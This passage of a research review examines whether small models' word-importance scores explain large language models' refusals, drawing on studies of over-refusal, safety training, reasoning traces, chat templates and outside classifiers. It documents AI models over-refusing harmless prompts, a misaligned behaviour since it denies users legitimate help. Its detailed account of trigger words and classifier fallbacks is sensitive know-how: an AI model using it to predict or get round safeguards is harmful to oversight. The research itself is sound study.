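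where r is the reliability of a table made from one prompt. Setting R(24) to 0.95 gives an r of about 0.44, so eight prompts should give a reliability of about 0.86 and 48 prompts about 0.97. With the earlier correction for measurement error, the range of 0.36 to 0.76 becomes roughly 0.39 to 0.83, and the range among the other seven models becomes 0.34 to 0.94. Most of the disagreement between the least similar models therefore seems to be real, unless their tables are much noisier than Qwen3.5-4B's.

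The corrected figures may even be too high. Zhang and colleagues chose the eight prompts whose individual rankings came closest to the full Qwen3.5-4B table, which probably reduces noise but may also favor agreement with that model. All seven tables use these same prompts, so any oddity in them affects every table alike.

### Changing the prompts can matter more than changing the model

Zhang and colleagues made a second table for Qwen3.5-4B from 40 ordinary prompts that the model almost never refuses. The second table's correlation with the first was 0.32, which is lower than the first table's correlation with any other model's table.

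Noise can't explain the correlation of only 0.32 between the two tables, because correcting for noise in both raises it only to 0.33. Tables made from two halves of the second set of prompts correlated at 0.93. Between the first table and the second, "hack" fell from the 99th percentile to the 49th, and "shoot" fell from the 91st to the 25th.

The two sets of prompts differ in length as well as in how often the model refuses them. The ordinary prompts were 90 to 170 words long, while the over-refused ones averaged 19 words, and a single added word may matter less at the end of a long text. The second table also seems to measure refusal less well. Words such as "proteins" and "phytoplankton" scored high in it, but adding them to prompts didn't change how often the model refused. On the 40 test words for Qwen3.5-4B, the second table's correlation with the changes in refusal was 0.55, compared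 with 0.92 for the first. A third table, made from harmful prompts, reached 0.88, so only the ordinary prompts gave a poor table.

Switching to the wrong kind of prompt lowered the correlation by 0.37, compared with an average of 0.08 for switching to another model. The two figures rest on partly different test words, but the gap between them is large. Word scores from ordinary prompts, where the surrogate isn't close to refusing, may therefore be a poor guide even to the surrogate's own refusals.

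This makes it hard to compare models, because prompts that are close calls for one may be easy for another. On a set of harmless OR-Bench prompts that most of the eight models refused, Qwen3.5-4B refused 93% of the time and Llama 3.2 3B only 13%. Llama's table was also the worst at predicting its own model's refusals, possibly because Llama would have answered most of the scanning prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, since Qwen3.5-0.8B refused only 33% of the time and had the most accurate table.

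### Late layers produce most of the effect

Zhang and colleagues also traced how a word changes the internal state of Qwen3.5-4B. The model did not pay more attention to a harm-related word than to a neutral one. At the point where the reply begins, total attention (summed over 128 heads) was 7.17 on the harm-related word and 7.36 on the neutral word, a difference within the margin of error.

Nearly all of the movement along the refusal direction came from layer 18 onward, out of the model's 32 layers. Multilayer perceptrons, the parts of each layer that process one position at a time, contributed 73%. Components that pass information between positions contributed the rest, but attention directly to the word accounted for only 1%.

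Information about the word still has to reach the point where the reply begins. Attention heads carry this information in value vectors, which are separate from the attention weights. Zhang and colleagues used these vectors to tell harm-related words from neutral ones with 92% to 98% accuracy, even for words they hadn't used to build the test. The model seems to detect the word early and use that information to produce a refusal much later.

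Raw attention weights would therefore be a poor way to find refusal words in Qwen3.5-4B. No attention measure had a correlation above 0.13 with the change in refusal, compared with 0.65 for movement along the direction. A surrogate and its target could pay the same attention to an alarming word even if the word made only one of them refuse. Zhang and colleagues traced only this model, so it is unknown whether other models produce the effect in the same way.

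### OverBench trains a copy of each model

*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (Pu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares many more models, including two closed ones, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. It introduces OverBench, a set of 450,000 harmless prompts tailored to 25 models and designed to make them refuse. To create these prompts, the researchers had to estimate which words trigger refusals in each model.

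For every target, they labeled which of 30,000 prompts it refused and trained a small classifier, DeBERTa-v3-base, to predict the refusals. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, and ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about demographic groups. They then ran integrated gradients on the classifier and adjusted each token's score for how common the token is:

adjusted score = integrated gradients score / frequency of the token in English

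Finally, GPT-4o mini wrote new harmless prompts around the three highest-scoring tokens.

Pu and colleagues report that models from the same family often had similar triggers. Qwen and Gemma models both frequently reacted to tokens such as "sneak" and "ians", while the Llama models' triggers were more varied. Some tokens, including ones related to theft and insults, ranked high across several families. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a shared core and more agreement within a family.

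The evidence is much weaker, however, because the scores describe the classifiers, not the language models. Yuan and colleagues ran their scoring methods on Llama 3.1 8B itself, but OverBench doesn't examine a target's internals or measure how its response changes when one word changes. Pu and colleagues also don't report how accurately the classifiers copied their targets. A classifier that had learned only roughly which prompts sound harmful could still produce a plausible list of triggers.

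The method makes the lists more alike. All 25 classifiers started from the same trained network, which already had associations between words, and used prompts from the same two datasets, so only the labels differed. The frequency adjustment also gives a token that is 100 times rarer than another 100 times the adjusted score for the same gradient result, so rare tokens tend to rank high in every classifier. The fragment "ians" could come from group names such as "Christians", in which case it would reflect the ToxiGen prompts as much as any model's safety training.

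Classifiers for different families started from the same network, so that network can't easily explain why similarity was greater within families. The extra similarity probably comes from the labels, because models in the same family tend to refuse the same prompts. But the labels reflect only the models' decisions, so if Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 27B refused the same prompts because of different words, their classifiers would receive the same labels and could end up with the same triggers.

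Pu and colleagues could check much of this with little extra work. Training two classifiers for the same target model, each from a different starting network, would show whether the triggers depend on the choice of classifier. Training another on human judgments of which prompts sound harmful would show how much similarity arises without a target model. A better test would use the OverBench prompts to see whether a model refuses prompts built from the triggers of other models in its family more often than prompts built from an unrelated model's triggers. Pu and colleagues collected 30,000 prompts that at least five models refused, which means many of the generated prompts trigger refusals in more than one model, but they don't break this down by family.

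### Family and size

Zhang and colleagues tested only one model family in several sizes. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 16 open Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by changing one phrase in a fixed prompt, the description of a person. For each of 15 descriptions, such as "a Black person" or "a Christian person", they asked the models how that person would rate the politeness or offensiveness of a text, or judge whether one sentence follows from another, and counted how often the models refused. Since the descriptions varied independently of the texts, differences in refusals between descriptions show which identity terms each model reacted to.

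Among models with many refusals, the Llama and Gemma models refused most often for Black and White people. On average, Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 refused 48% of the time for a Black person and 41% for a White person, and the Gemma 2 models refused 9% and 6% of the time. Qwen1.5-32B refused most often for non-binary and transgender people. The terms that drew the most refusals therefore overlap only partly across the three families. Overall averages hide this because the Llama 2 models refused far more often than the others.

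The choice of model had more influence on refusals than the task, the description or the wording. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found no consistent effect of size. These are the refusal rates for rating offensiveness:

| Models | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 76.5% | 87.4% |
| Qwen1.5, 7B and 32B | 0.4% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B | 0.2% | 0% |
| Gemma 2, 9B and 27B | 13.2% | 3.8% |

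A model's generation often mattered more than its size. Llama 3 8B refused 23.5% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 6.1%, although both are the same size and from the same company. Qwen1.5-7B would be a poor surrogate for Qwen1.5-32B on this task because it almost never refuses. A researcher could still compute its refusal log-odds, but would be explaining small changes in a model that is far from refusing.

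Pu and colleagues also found that trends differed between families, with false refusals falling with size in the Llama models and rising in the Gemma and Qwen models. Models of the same version usually had similar rates, though. The models that Yuan and colleagues tested show no simple pattern either. On harmless prompts like the one about strangling Christmas lights, Qwen2-VL 7B refused 40% of the time. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, refused none of the prompts. DeepSeek-Coder, with 16 billion, fully refused none and partially refused 8%. These models also differ in purpose, since Qwen2-VL handles images and DeepSeek-Coder specializes in programming.

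### Safety training can change the words a model reacts to

Safety training may explain the differences between the families. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested its effect by training the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B, in two ways. One version learned from responses that opened with a standard refusal and then gave a reason. The other learned from the same responses with the opening refusal removed. They then examined which words most affected each version's first output token on harmless prompts that look harmful, and sorted the results by hand.

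On 79 prompts from XSTest, a set of such requests, the version trained on standard refusals relied mainly on a risky-looking word in 48 cases and on words that carried the request's meaning in only 7. The version trained on reasons relied on words that carried the meaning in 78. The two versions have the same size, architecture and original training, so by most standards each should be an ideal surrogate for the other. They also made different decisions, with the first answering 39% of harmless XSTest prompts and the second 71%, so some of the difference in words may be linked to the difference in decisions.

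A further experiment tied refusals to particular words. Kim and Kim took 256 harmful requests and added the standard refusal only to responses where the request contained a chosen keyword, about 51 of them. They repeated this for five keywords and tested each resulting model on 50 harmless prompts per keyword:

| Keyword | Answered, no standard refusals | Answered, refusals tied to this keyword | Answered, refusals tied to another keyword (average) |
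|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 83% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 82.5% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 65.5% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88.5% |

Each model answered fewer prompts containing its own keyword. The last column gives the fairest comparison, with drops of 6 to 16.5 points. This comparison matters for "money", because most of its apparent 24-point drop also occurred when the refusals were tied to other keywords. With 50 prompts per keyword, the smallest effect is only three prompts, but all five effects went in the expected direction. About fifty training examples seem to be enough to make a model noticeably more sensitive to a word.

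Models can learn to refuse harmless wording in the same way. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from a safety-training dataset and removed the harmful part. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 8B with its safeguards removed refused 4% of these harmless remnants. After training on a mix of harmful and ordinary requests, it refused 71%. As Xue and colleagues rewrote the remnants to resemble the training requests less and less, refusals fell to 45%. Two models trained on similar safety data could therefore share harmless-looking triggers that a list of suspicious words would miss.

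Models trained on the same safety data can still react differently, however. Xue and colleagues gave the same safety training to Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, again using versions with their safeguards removed. Afterward both refused more than 99% of a set of harmless OR-Bench prompts. They differed on a set of school mathematics problems, which looked nothing like the examples they had learned to refuse. The Llama model refused 96% of these problems and the Qwen model only 30%.

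## Do the words of the prompt decide a large model's refusal?

Importance scores cover only the words a user typed. A refusal can also depend on the reasoning a model writes before it answers, on the formatting around the prompt, and on separate programs that screen requests. Some words matter only in combination. In each case, a surrogate's word scores could match the target's exactly and still miss what decided the outcome.

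### The model's own reasoning

A model that answers immediately must choose whether to refuse by its first few words. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought first and could decide anywhere in it. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) looked for the decision in four open models. Three (DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B) are distilled, meaning they learned to reason by imitating a much larger model. The fourth, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and its safety training taught it to reason about written policies.

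For each of 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts, a model wrote five traces, and then five answers to each trace. A judge model scored every answer from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). If the trace had no influence, answers that followed the same trace would vary as much as answers that followed different ones. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores:

| Model | All answers to a prompt | Answers to the same trace |
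|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this drop is a side effect of splitting the answers into small groups. If 24 of a prompt's 25 answers are refusals and one complies fully, the overall standard deviation is 0.196, but the average standard deviation within the five groups is 0.08, whichever trace the odd answer followed. This effect could account for much of the drop in the three distilled models, and shuffling the answers between traces would show how much. GPT-OSS-20B's figure fell to a fifteenth, a drop far too large for this effect to explain.

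One prompt asked for a social media post arguing that surrogacy should be banned. GPT-OSS-20B wrote the post after two of its five reasoning traces and refused after the other three, and the ten answers to each trace were almost always consistent. Because the prompt was the same every time, its words can't explain why one run ended in a refusal and another didn't, only affect how often each kind of trace occurs.

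To find where in the trace the outcome was settled, Yamaguchi and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence and had the model write the rest ten times from each cut. They used 32 prompts per model, chosen because the trace strongly affected the outcome, so the results don't describe prompts in general. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the outcome was mostly settled early, often by the first sentence. Of two openings that differed by a few words, one could lead to refusal nearly every time and the other almost never. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled gradually over the whole trace.

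The same openings had broadly similar effects in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. That model was built on an Alibaba model and the other on a Meta one, but both were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A shared teacher may make two models more alike in this respect than their base models suggest. Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test whether the openings have similar effects in DeepSeek-R1 itself, which is far larger, though this matters more to anyone who wants to use a small model as a surrogate.

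Other evidence suggests that refusal depends on both the written reasoning and the model's internal state. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that changing the activations of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reversed 39% of refusals when the reasoning stayed the same and 70% when there was no reasoning, so the reasoning evidently prevented some reversals.

But some decisions come before the reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could read from a reasoning model's activations whether it would call a software tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. When they changed the activations to flip the decision, the reasoning often rationalized the new decision instead of resisting it. The study covered tool calls, not refusals. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that choose whether to intervene or hold back, and found that the timing depends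 on training. The decision became easy to read only near the end of the trace in a model trained to reason, but was easy to read from the start in one that classified directly. It is therefore not safe to assume either that a large model's trace contains its decision or that it doesn't.

The reasoning trace also makes first-token scores unreliable. *First Token Matters* (2026) shows that reasoning models tend to start with a word like "Okay" whether or not they go on to refuse.

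### Masking words while the reasoning stays fixed

Prompt words still matter to reasoning models. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, scored them by replacing one token at a time with a neutral mask and measuring how the probability of the model's refusal changed:

score of xᵢ = | average over refusal tokens yₜ of [ log P(yₜ | masked prompt, r, earlier y) − log P(yₜ | full prompt, r, earlier y) ] |

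Here r is the reasoning the model wrote for the full prompt. The result was averaged over three prompt formats. GPT-4o then wrote harmless requests around the highest-scoring words, and the model was trained to answer them.

This gave them a test with the control that Yuan and colleagues' remedies lacked, because they repeated the training with words chosen in other ways. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

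| How they chose the words | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training examples | 48.7% | 90.2% |
| At random | 35.3% | 80.2% |
| Gradients | 34.3% | 80.1% |
| Attention | 32.7% | 85.3% |
| Masking | 28.0% | 85.9% |

Choosing words by masking reduced over-refusal the most, so masking finds words that affect refusal. But choosing words at random achieved about two thirds of that reduction. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, whichever words they share.

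The score is also limited because it has no sign and measures the probability of one particular refusal text. If the refusal mentions hacking, masking "hacking" in the prompt could make that text less likely without making the model any more willing to help.

The bigger limit is that r never changes. Suppose the trace includes a remark that the user wants to kill something and that this may be dangerous. Masking "kill" in the prompt then has little effect, because the model can still read the word in its own reasoning. Write ℓ(x, r) for the refusal log-odds given prompt x and trace r, x′ for the prompt without the word, and r′ for a trace the model writes after reading x′. The word's total effect splits into two parts:

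ℓ(x, r) − ℓ(x′, r′) = [ ℓ(x, r) − ℓ(x′, r) ] + [ ℓ(x′, r) − ℓ(x′, r′) ]

The first bracket is the direct effect, and the second is the effect through the reasoning. Suppose, for illustration, that ℓ is +3.0 for the full prompt, +2.8 with "kill" masked and the original trace kept, and −2.0 with "kill" masked and a new trace generated. The direct effect is then 0.2, and the effect through the reasoning is 4.8. A method that holds r fixed measures only the direct effect, so it misses 4.8 of the word's total effect of 5.0.

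Liu, Sun and colleagues hold the trace fixed to separate the final decision from the exploration before it, which also reduces the computation needed for scoring. Measuring the total effect requires the model to write several new traces for each shortened prompt, because traces vary. A small surrogate model used as in AttriBoT would also pick up only the direct effect if it scored a large model's refusal while reading the large model's own trace.

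### The template and the last positions before the answer

Chat software wraps every prompt in a template, a set of formatting tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the reply begins. Models seem to compute refusal at these tokens. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* examined Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as violence or legal caution.

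The researchers looked for features that affected refusal in seven categories of harmful request. They treated features important in all seven as refusal features and the rest as harm features. Suppressing the harm features lowered the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing a hundred times as many random features lowered it by 5% and 19%. So a dangerous word activates a harm feature, which helps activate the refusal features. The refusal features are most active on the template tokens after the user's last word.

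When the researchers removed those tokens, the refusal features became much weaker and both models refused less. They attributed the drop in refusals to the unfamiliar input, not necessarily to the weaker features, because the models had always seen these tokens in safety training.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found strong safety signals on the tokens that introduce the reply in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models, so the pattern is not limited to one model family. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) describes a similar sequence in a medical model. Signs of concern appeared while the model was reading 11 of the 14 requests it refused and none of 20 harmless ones, but signs of refusal mostly appeared once it began to answer. The same signs of concern also appeared for other requests that the model answered. The sample is too small to give reliable rates, but it clearly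 shows that a model can detect danger without refusing.

The template's influence is a limited problem for word scores, because the template is the same for every prompt and so can't explain why a model refuses one request and answers another. A leave-one-out score also includes any influence a word has through the template tokens. But the template can change how readily the model refuses overall and how strongly it reacts to a word. For example, *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports that in a model running with its reasoning switched off, some attention heads supported refusal by attending to the empty space where the reasoning would have gone, which contains no user words.

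Safety training can make a model depend on its template. Liu, Sun and colleagues measured how often models handled harmful requests safely with the template and without it. The gaps are in percentage points, for models before safety training, after training on example responses, and after reinforcement learning:

| Model | Gap before | Gap, examples | Gap, reinforcement | Over-refusal, examples | Over-refusal, reinforcement |
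|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8 | 15.8 | 13.5 | 43.0% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.2 | 12.8 | 6.5 | 48.7% | 74.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −1.3 | 7.6 | 11.7 | 45.0% | 42.3% |

Both DeepSeek models developed a gap during safety training. During reinforcement learning, the gap grew for roughly the first 40 steps, then narrowed while over-refusal kept rising. Liu, Sun and colleagues interpret this as a shift from relying on the template to relying on alarming words. If they are right, two copies of one model could rely on different cues just because one trained for longer.

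Reasoning models have a second set of formatting tokens, at the end of their reasoning trace. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked an internal refusal signal through the reasoning and found that it dropped sharply at the last positions before the answer in poorly aligned models. In better-aligned ones, such as Qwen3's reasoning models, it dropped little or rose. A surrogate and a target could therefore respond alike to every word in the prompt and still diverge a few tokens before the answer.

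### Cues that work together

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a refusal that depends on two words at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refuses to write one for cleaning with both, because together they produce a toxic gas.

Here are two invented models that both refuse this request. The figures are refusal log-odds:

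| Words in the prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −10 | −4 |
| "Bleach" only | −4 | −4 |
| "Ammonia" only | −4 | −4 |
| Both | +2 | +2 |

Removing either word lowers the log-odds by 6 in both models, so their leave-one-out scores are identical. But Model A treats each word as a warning sign, and Model B reacts only to the pair. The interaction is the part of the effect that the separate words don't account for:

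I = ℓ(both) − ℓ(bleach only) − ℓ(ammonia only) + ℓ(neither)

The interaction between the two words is 0 for Model A and 6 for Model B. Calculating it requires a prompt with both words removed, which leave-one-out scoring doesn't use. Shapley values do use that prompt, and they differ between the models, with 6 per word in Model A and 3 in Model B.

Deletion can also miss cues altogether, as it did with the two redundant alarming words in the earlier example. It also misses them when a request contains three mildly suspicious phrases and any two are enough to cause a refusal.

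Safety training could easily produce cues like these. Xue and colleagues found that models learn to refuse the harmless remnants of harmful training requests. One remnant can contain several cues, such as "can you help me" and the idea of making a video. In the model's internal representations, the harmless requests it refused were closer to these remnants than the ones it answered were.

The remedy supports this account. The Llama 3 8B model that refused 96% of school mathematics problems had also trained on about 22,000 general-purpose examples of helpful answers. When 248 harmless examples built from the remnants replaced those, it refused 1%. The experiments don't show whether the cues interact. Refusals fell steadily as the wording moved away from the training examples, but that would also happen if each cue independently added a little to the log-odds of refusal.

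Studies of models' internal features provide evidence of real interactions. *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t* models non-linear interactions between refusal features in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Lindsey and colleagues traced how features combine in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. They built a more readable replacement for parts of the model, with 30 million features, and followed which features led to "I", the usual first word of its refusals. They then checked the result by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

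When a user asks how to make a bomb, features for "bomb" combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for dangerous requests, which combine with features for a conversation between a person and an assistant, and the model refuses. In another case, the model had begun to answer a disguised version of the request. Boosting a feature for making a bomb could make it refuse immediately, while boosting only features for the word "bomb" raised the chance of refusal to at most 6%.

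This is good evidence that the combination mattered more than the alarming word, at least in that case. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present successes. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small production model from 2024, and Anthropic's larger models may work differently.

They also found that most features for specific harms are active in ordinary text, while the general features for harmful requests are mostly active in conversations with an assistant. They suggest that a model learns about kinds of harm in its original training and that later training connects these to refusal. If so, a surrogate trained on similar text might detect the same kinds of harm as its target but connect them to refusal differently.

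### Classifiers outside the model

Sometimes a separate system decides whether a large model answers. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* announced that Fable 5 would come with classifiers, separate AI systems that check for certain kinds of request. When one detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic tells users when this happens and said it happens in under 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted, so the same request can have different outcomes even when the weights are the same.

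Let c be the chance that a classifier stops a request and m the chance that the model would refuse it otherwise. If the two are independent, the chance that the main model doesn't help is

c + (1 − c) · m

With c at 0.95 and m at 0.10, the probability that the request fails is 95.5%. Removing a word that accounts for all of m lowers it only to 95%. A surrogate could therefore explain the model's own refusals perfectly and still explain almost nothing about why the user's request failed.

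An update in August showed how much depends on the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the rules for the company's biology classifier and retraining it cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The update would have made any earlier study of which biology words Fable 5 blocks out of date, even if the main model hadn't changed.

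Prompt words can still determine the outcome in these cases, but they do so through the classifier. Deleting words and resubmitting the request to the whole system would show which ones matter. The classifiers also check the model's output, so some blocks depend on the reply. Researchers have to record which model responded, because a fallback to Opus looks like ordinary compliance to a judge that only reads the text.

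Outsiders can't always tell which part of a system acted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes both classifiers and training that teaches the model itself to decline. The programmer Simon Willison noted in June 2026 that Anthropic had planned to limit Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models without telling the user. After an outcry, the company agreed to make that safeguard visible.

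Anthropic says its classifiers are smaller than the model they protect. For blocks made by such classifiers, a small classifier trained on the system's decisions, like the one Reuter and Schulze trained on ChatGPT's, might be a more natural surrogate than a small chat model.

### What differs between small and large models

The clearest difference is the classifiers. A researcher who downloads an open model normally runs the weights alone, while a company can surround its most capable model with other systems. Anthropic ties Fable 5's strictest safeguards to its capabilities and falls back to a less capable model. But this is a difference between products, since a company could put the same classifiers around a small model.

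The claim that larger models deliberate more before refusing is conjecture, supported by suggestive evidence at best. Refusals formed early in an 8-billion-parameter model and gradually in a 20-billion-parameter one, but the two models' training also differed greatly, and Yamaguchi and colleagues say they can't separate the causes. They suspect distillation, which may teach a model to copy the appearance of deliberation without its function. A safer conclusion is that a surrogate that doesn't reason is a poor match for a target that does, whatever their sizes.

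Template effects appear in models from 2 billion parameters up, and their relation to size is unclear. In the comparison by Liu, Sun and colleagues, the template gap shrank as model size increased from 4 to 14 billion parameters, before safety training and after training on examples, but not after reinforcement learning. Over-refusal showed no steady trend with size after either kind of training. The smallest of their three models came from a different series than the other two, so the shrinking gap may have little to do with size.

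Model size would most plausibly matter for combinations of words, because the effect of some combinations depends on knowledge. A model that hasn't learned what bleach and ammonia produce can't refuse for that reason, and small models learn fewer facts. But none of these studies measured interactions between words in small and large models from the same family, so this is also a guess. Testing it would take little compute. A twenty-word prompt has 190 pairs of words, so testing every word and every pair takes 211 versions of the prompt. On open models such as the Qwen3.5 family that Zhang and colleagues scored, each version needs only one run if the model answers without reasoning.

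## Do similar internals and shared weaknesses show shared reasons?

Few studies compare two models' refusals word by word, so people who rely on a surrogate often use indirect evidence to argue that the same words drive both models' refusals. Models arrange the same inputs in similar ways internally, they refuse many of the same prompts, and some inputs that defeat one model's safety training also defeat another's. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) explicitly conclude from such evidence that the same words matter across models in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*. They found that models agree on which prompts tend to cause refusals, so they use one model's token importance scores to estimate another's.

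The observations are mostly right, but models with quite different reasons could produce them too.

### Counting shared neighbours

Representational similarity is the degree to which two models arrange the same inputs alike in their internal activations. A popular measure of it compares neighbours. For each of n inputs, the researcher lists the k other inputs with the closest activations in model A, does the same in model B, and counts how many appear on both lists:

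overlap = (1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists for input i. Here is an invented example with five requests and k = 1:

| Request | Nearest in model A | Nearest in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Kill a Python process | 2 | 3 |
| 2. Stop a frozen program | 1 | 1 |
| 3. Kill a wasp | 4 | 1 |
| 4. Trap a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| 5. Bake a cake | 4 | 2 |

The models agree on two requests out of five, so the overlap is 0.4. Unrelated models would average k/(n − 1), which is 0.25 here. Another version of the measure divides the number of matching links by the number of distinct links across both models. For the same data, that gives 2/8, or 0.25, so scores from different versions aren't comparable.

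Model A groups the requests by topic, while model B puts the two "kill" requests together. That difference could easily affect refusals, but the overlap score doesn't show it.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) used this measure to argue that AI models are converging on a shared representation of the world. One of its reasons is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so models that learn more tasks have fewer options. The paper found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of image captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the images.

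Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) narrowed the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They showed that some similarity scores rise simply because larger models have longer lists of activations and more layers to compare, and corrected for this by shuffling the inputs to see what score chance would produce. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and one common measure of overall similarity from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation with neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched vision models more closely on which inputs were neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

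*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. For each model, the researchers linked all the inputs into a single network with the smallest possible total distance, and more capable models shared more of these links. The trend weakened when the distances also had to match.

Most of this evidence compares text models with image models, where agreement is fragile. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that neighbour overlap between text and image models shrank by a factor of 50 as the number of inputs grew, while overlap between models of the same kind shrank by at most a factor of two. Two language models therefore probably share a good deal of structure.

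But neighbour overlap is weak evidence of how models treat single words. A prompt and the same prompt with one word missing will usually be close neighbours in any model. The word's importance score depends on the small shift between them, and Chlenski and colleagues found that the size of such shifts is much more similar across models than their alignment with the answer.

### Safety directions that carry over between models

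A stronger kind of evidence comes from taking a safety-related direction from one model and using it in another. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, did this with language models and image generators:

1. They gave a language model 1,000 pairs of prompts, each with a safe and an unsafe version of the same scene.
2. They averaged the difference between the model's activations for the two versions, which gave a direction from unsafe to safe.
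3. They learned a mapping from the language model's activations to those of the image generator's text encoder (the part that reads the prompt), using 27,000 harmless texts.
4. They passed the direction through the mapping, rescaled it and added it to the encoder's activations while it read new prompts.

The generators then received 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of requests that tend to produce inappropriate images. The table shows the percentage of images that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe. The mapped directions all use the same simple linear mapping:

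| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 28.6 | 38.4 | 30.4 |
| Generator's own | 8.5 | 9.6 | 16.3 | 9.1 |
| Mapped from Llama 3.1 8B | 11.0 | 12.4 | 17.1 | 10.5 |
| Mapped from Mistral 7B | 10.6 | 11.8 | 17.4 | 10.8 |
| Mapped from Qwen3.5-9B | 15.0 | 16.1 | 15.1 | 10.1 |
| Names of harm categories | 14.9 | 17.9 | 40.7 | 28.3 |
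| Random | 28.1 | 29.9 | 22.2 | 17.1 |

The mapped directions worked nearly as well as the ones computed in the generators, even though the models differ a lot and the mapping was learned only from harmless text.

The controls make the result less clear-cut. A random direction achieved 76% of the Llama direction's reduction on Qwen-Image and 67% on Z-Image-Turbo, partly by making the images worse. The random direction did almost nothing on the two Flux generators, but there Poppi and colleagues had another control, which joined the names of six categories of harm into one string and used the encoder's own activations for that string as the direction. It achieved 80% of the Llama direction's reduction on Flux1-Schnell and 66% on Flux1-Dev. On Flux1-Schnell it did as well as the direction from Qwen3.5-9B, though the images fitted their prompts slightly less well. So in every generator, a control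 that didn't use another model's safety direction achieved about two thirds or more of the Llama direction's reduction.

A stricter mapping, which can rotate the activations but not stretch them, reduced unsafe images further in most cases. With the Llama direction, it cut them to 0.2% on Z-Image-Turbo. It also more than doubled a standard measure of how far the images depart from a reference set, so some of that reduction probably came from damage to the images.

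Larger source models weren't clearly better. On Flux1-Schnell, replacing Qwen3.5-9B with a 27-billion-parameter version made almost no difference. Larger Llama and Mistral models reduced unsafe images less but preserved quality better.

Even without these complications, the experiment couldn't show which words matter. The researchers added the same vector to every token:

new activation of token i = old activation of token i + α · v

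Here v is the direction and α sets its strength. Neither depends on i, so "corpse" and "sidewalk" are shifted by the same amount in the same direction. The generators also produce a milder image instead of refusing.

In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) studied only language models and tested refusal. They took seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and, for each of the 42 ordered pairs, trained a network to predict one model's activations from the other's. Earlier methods usually matched each layer to a single layer at a similar depth. Their method learns a weighted mix of layers, and the weights can change with the prompt.

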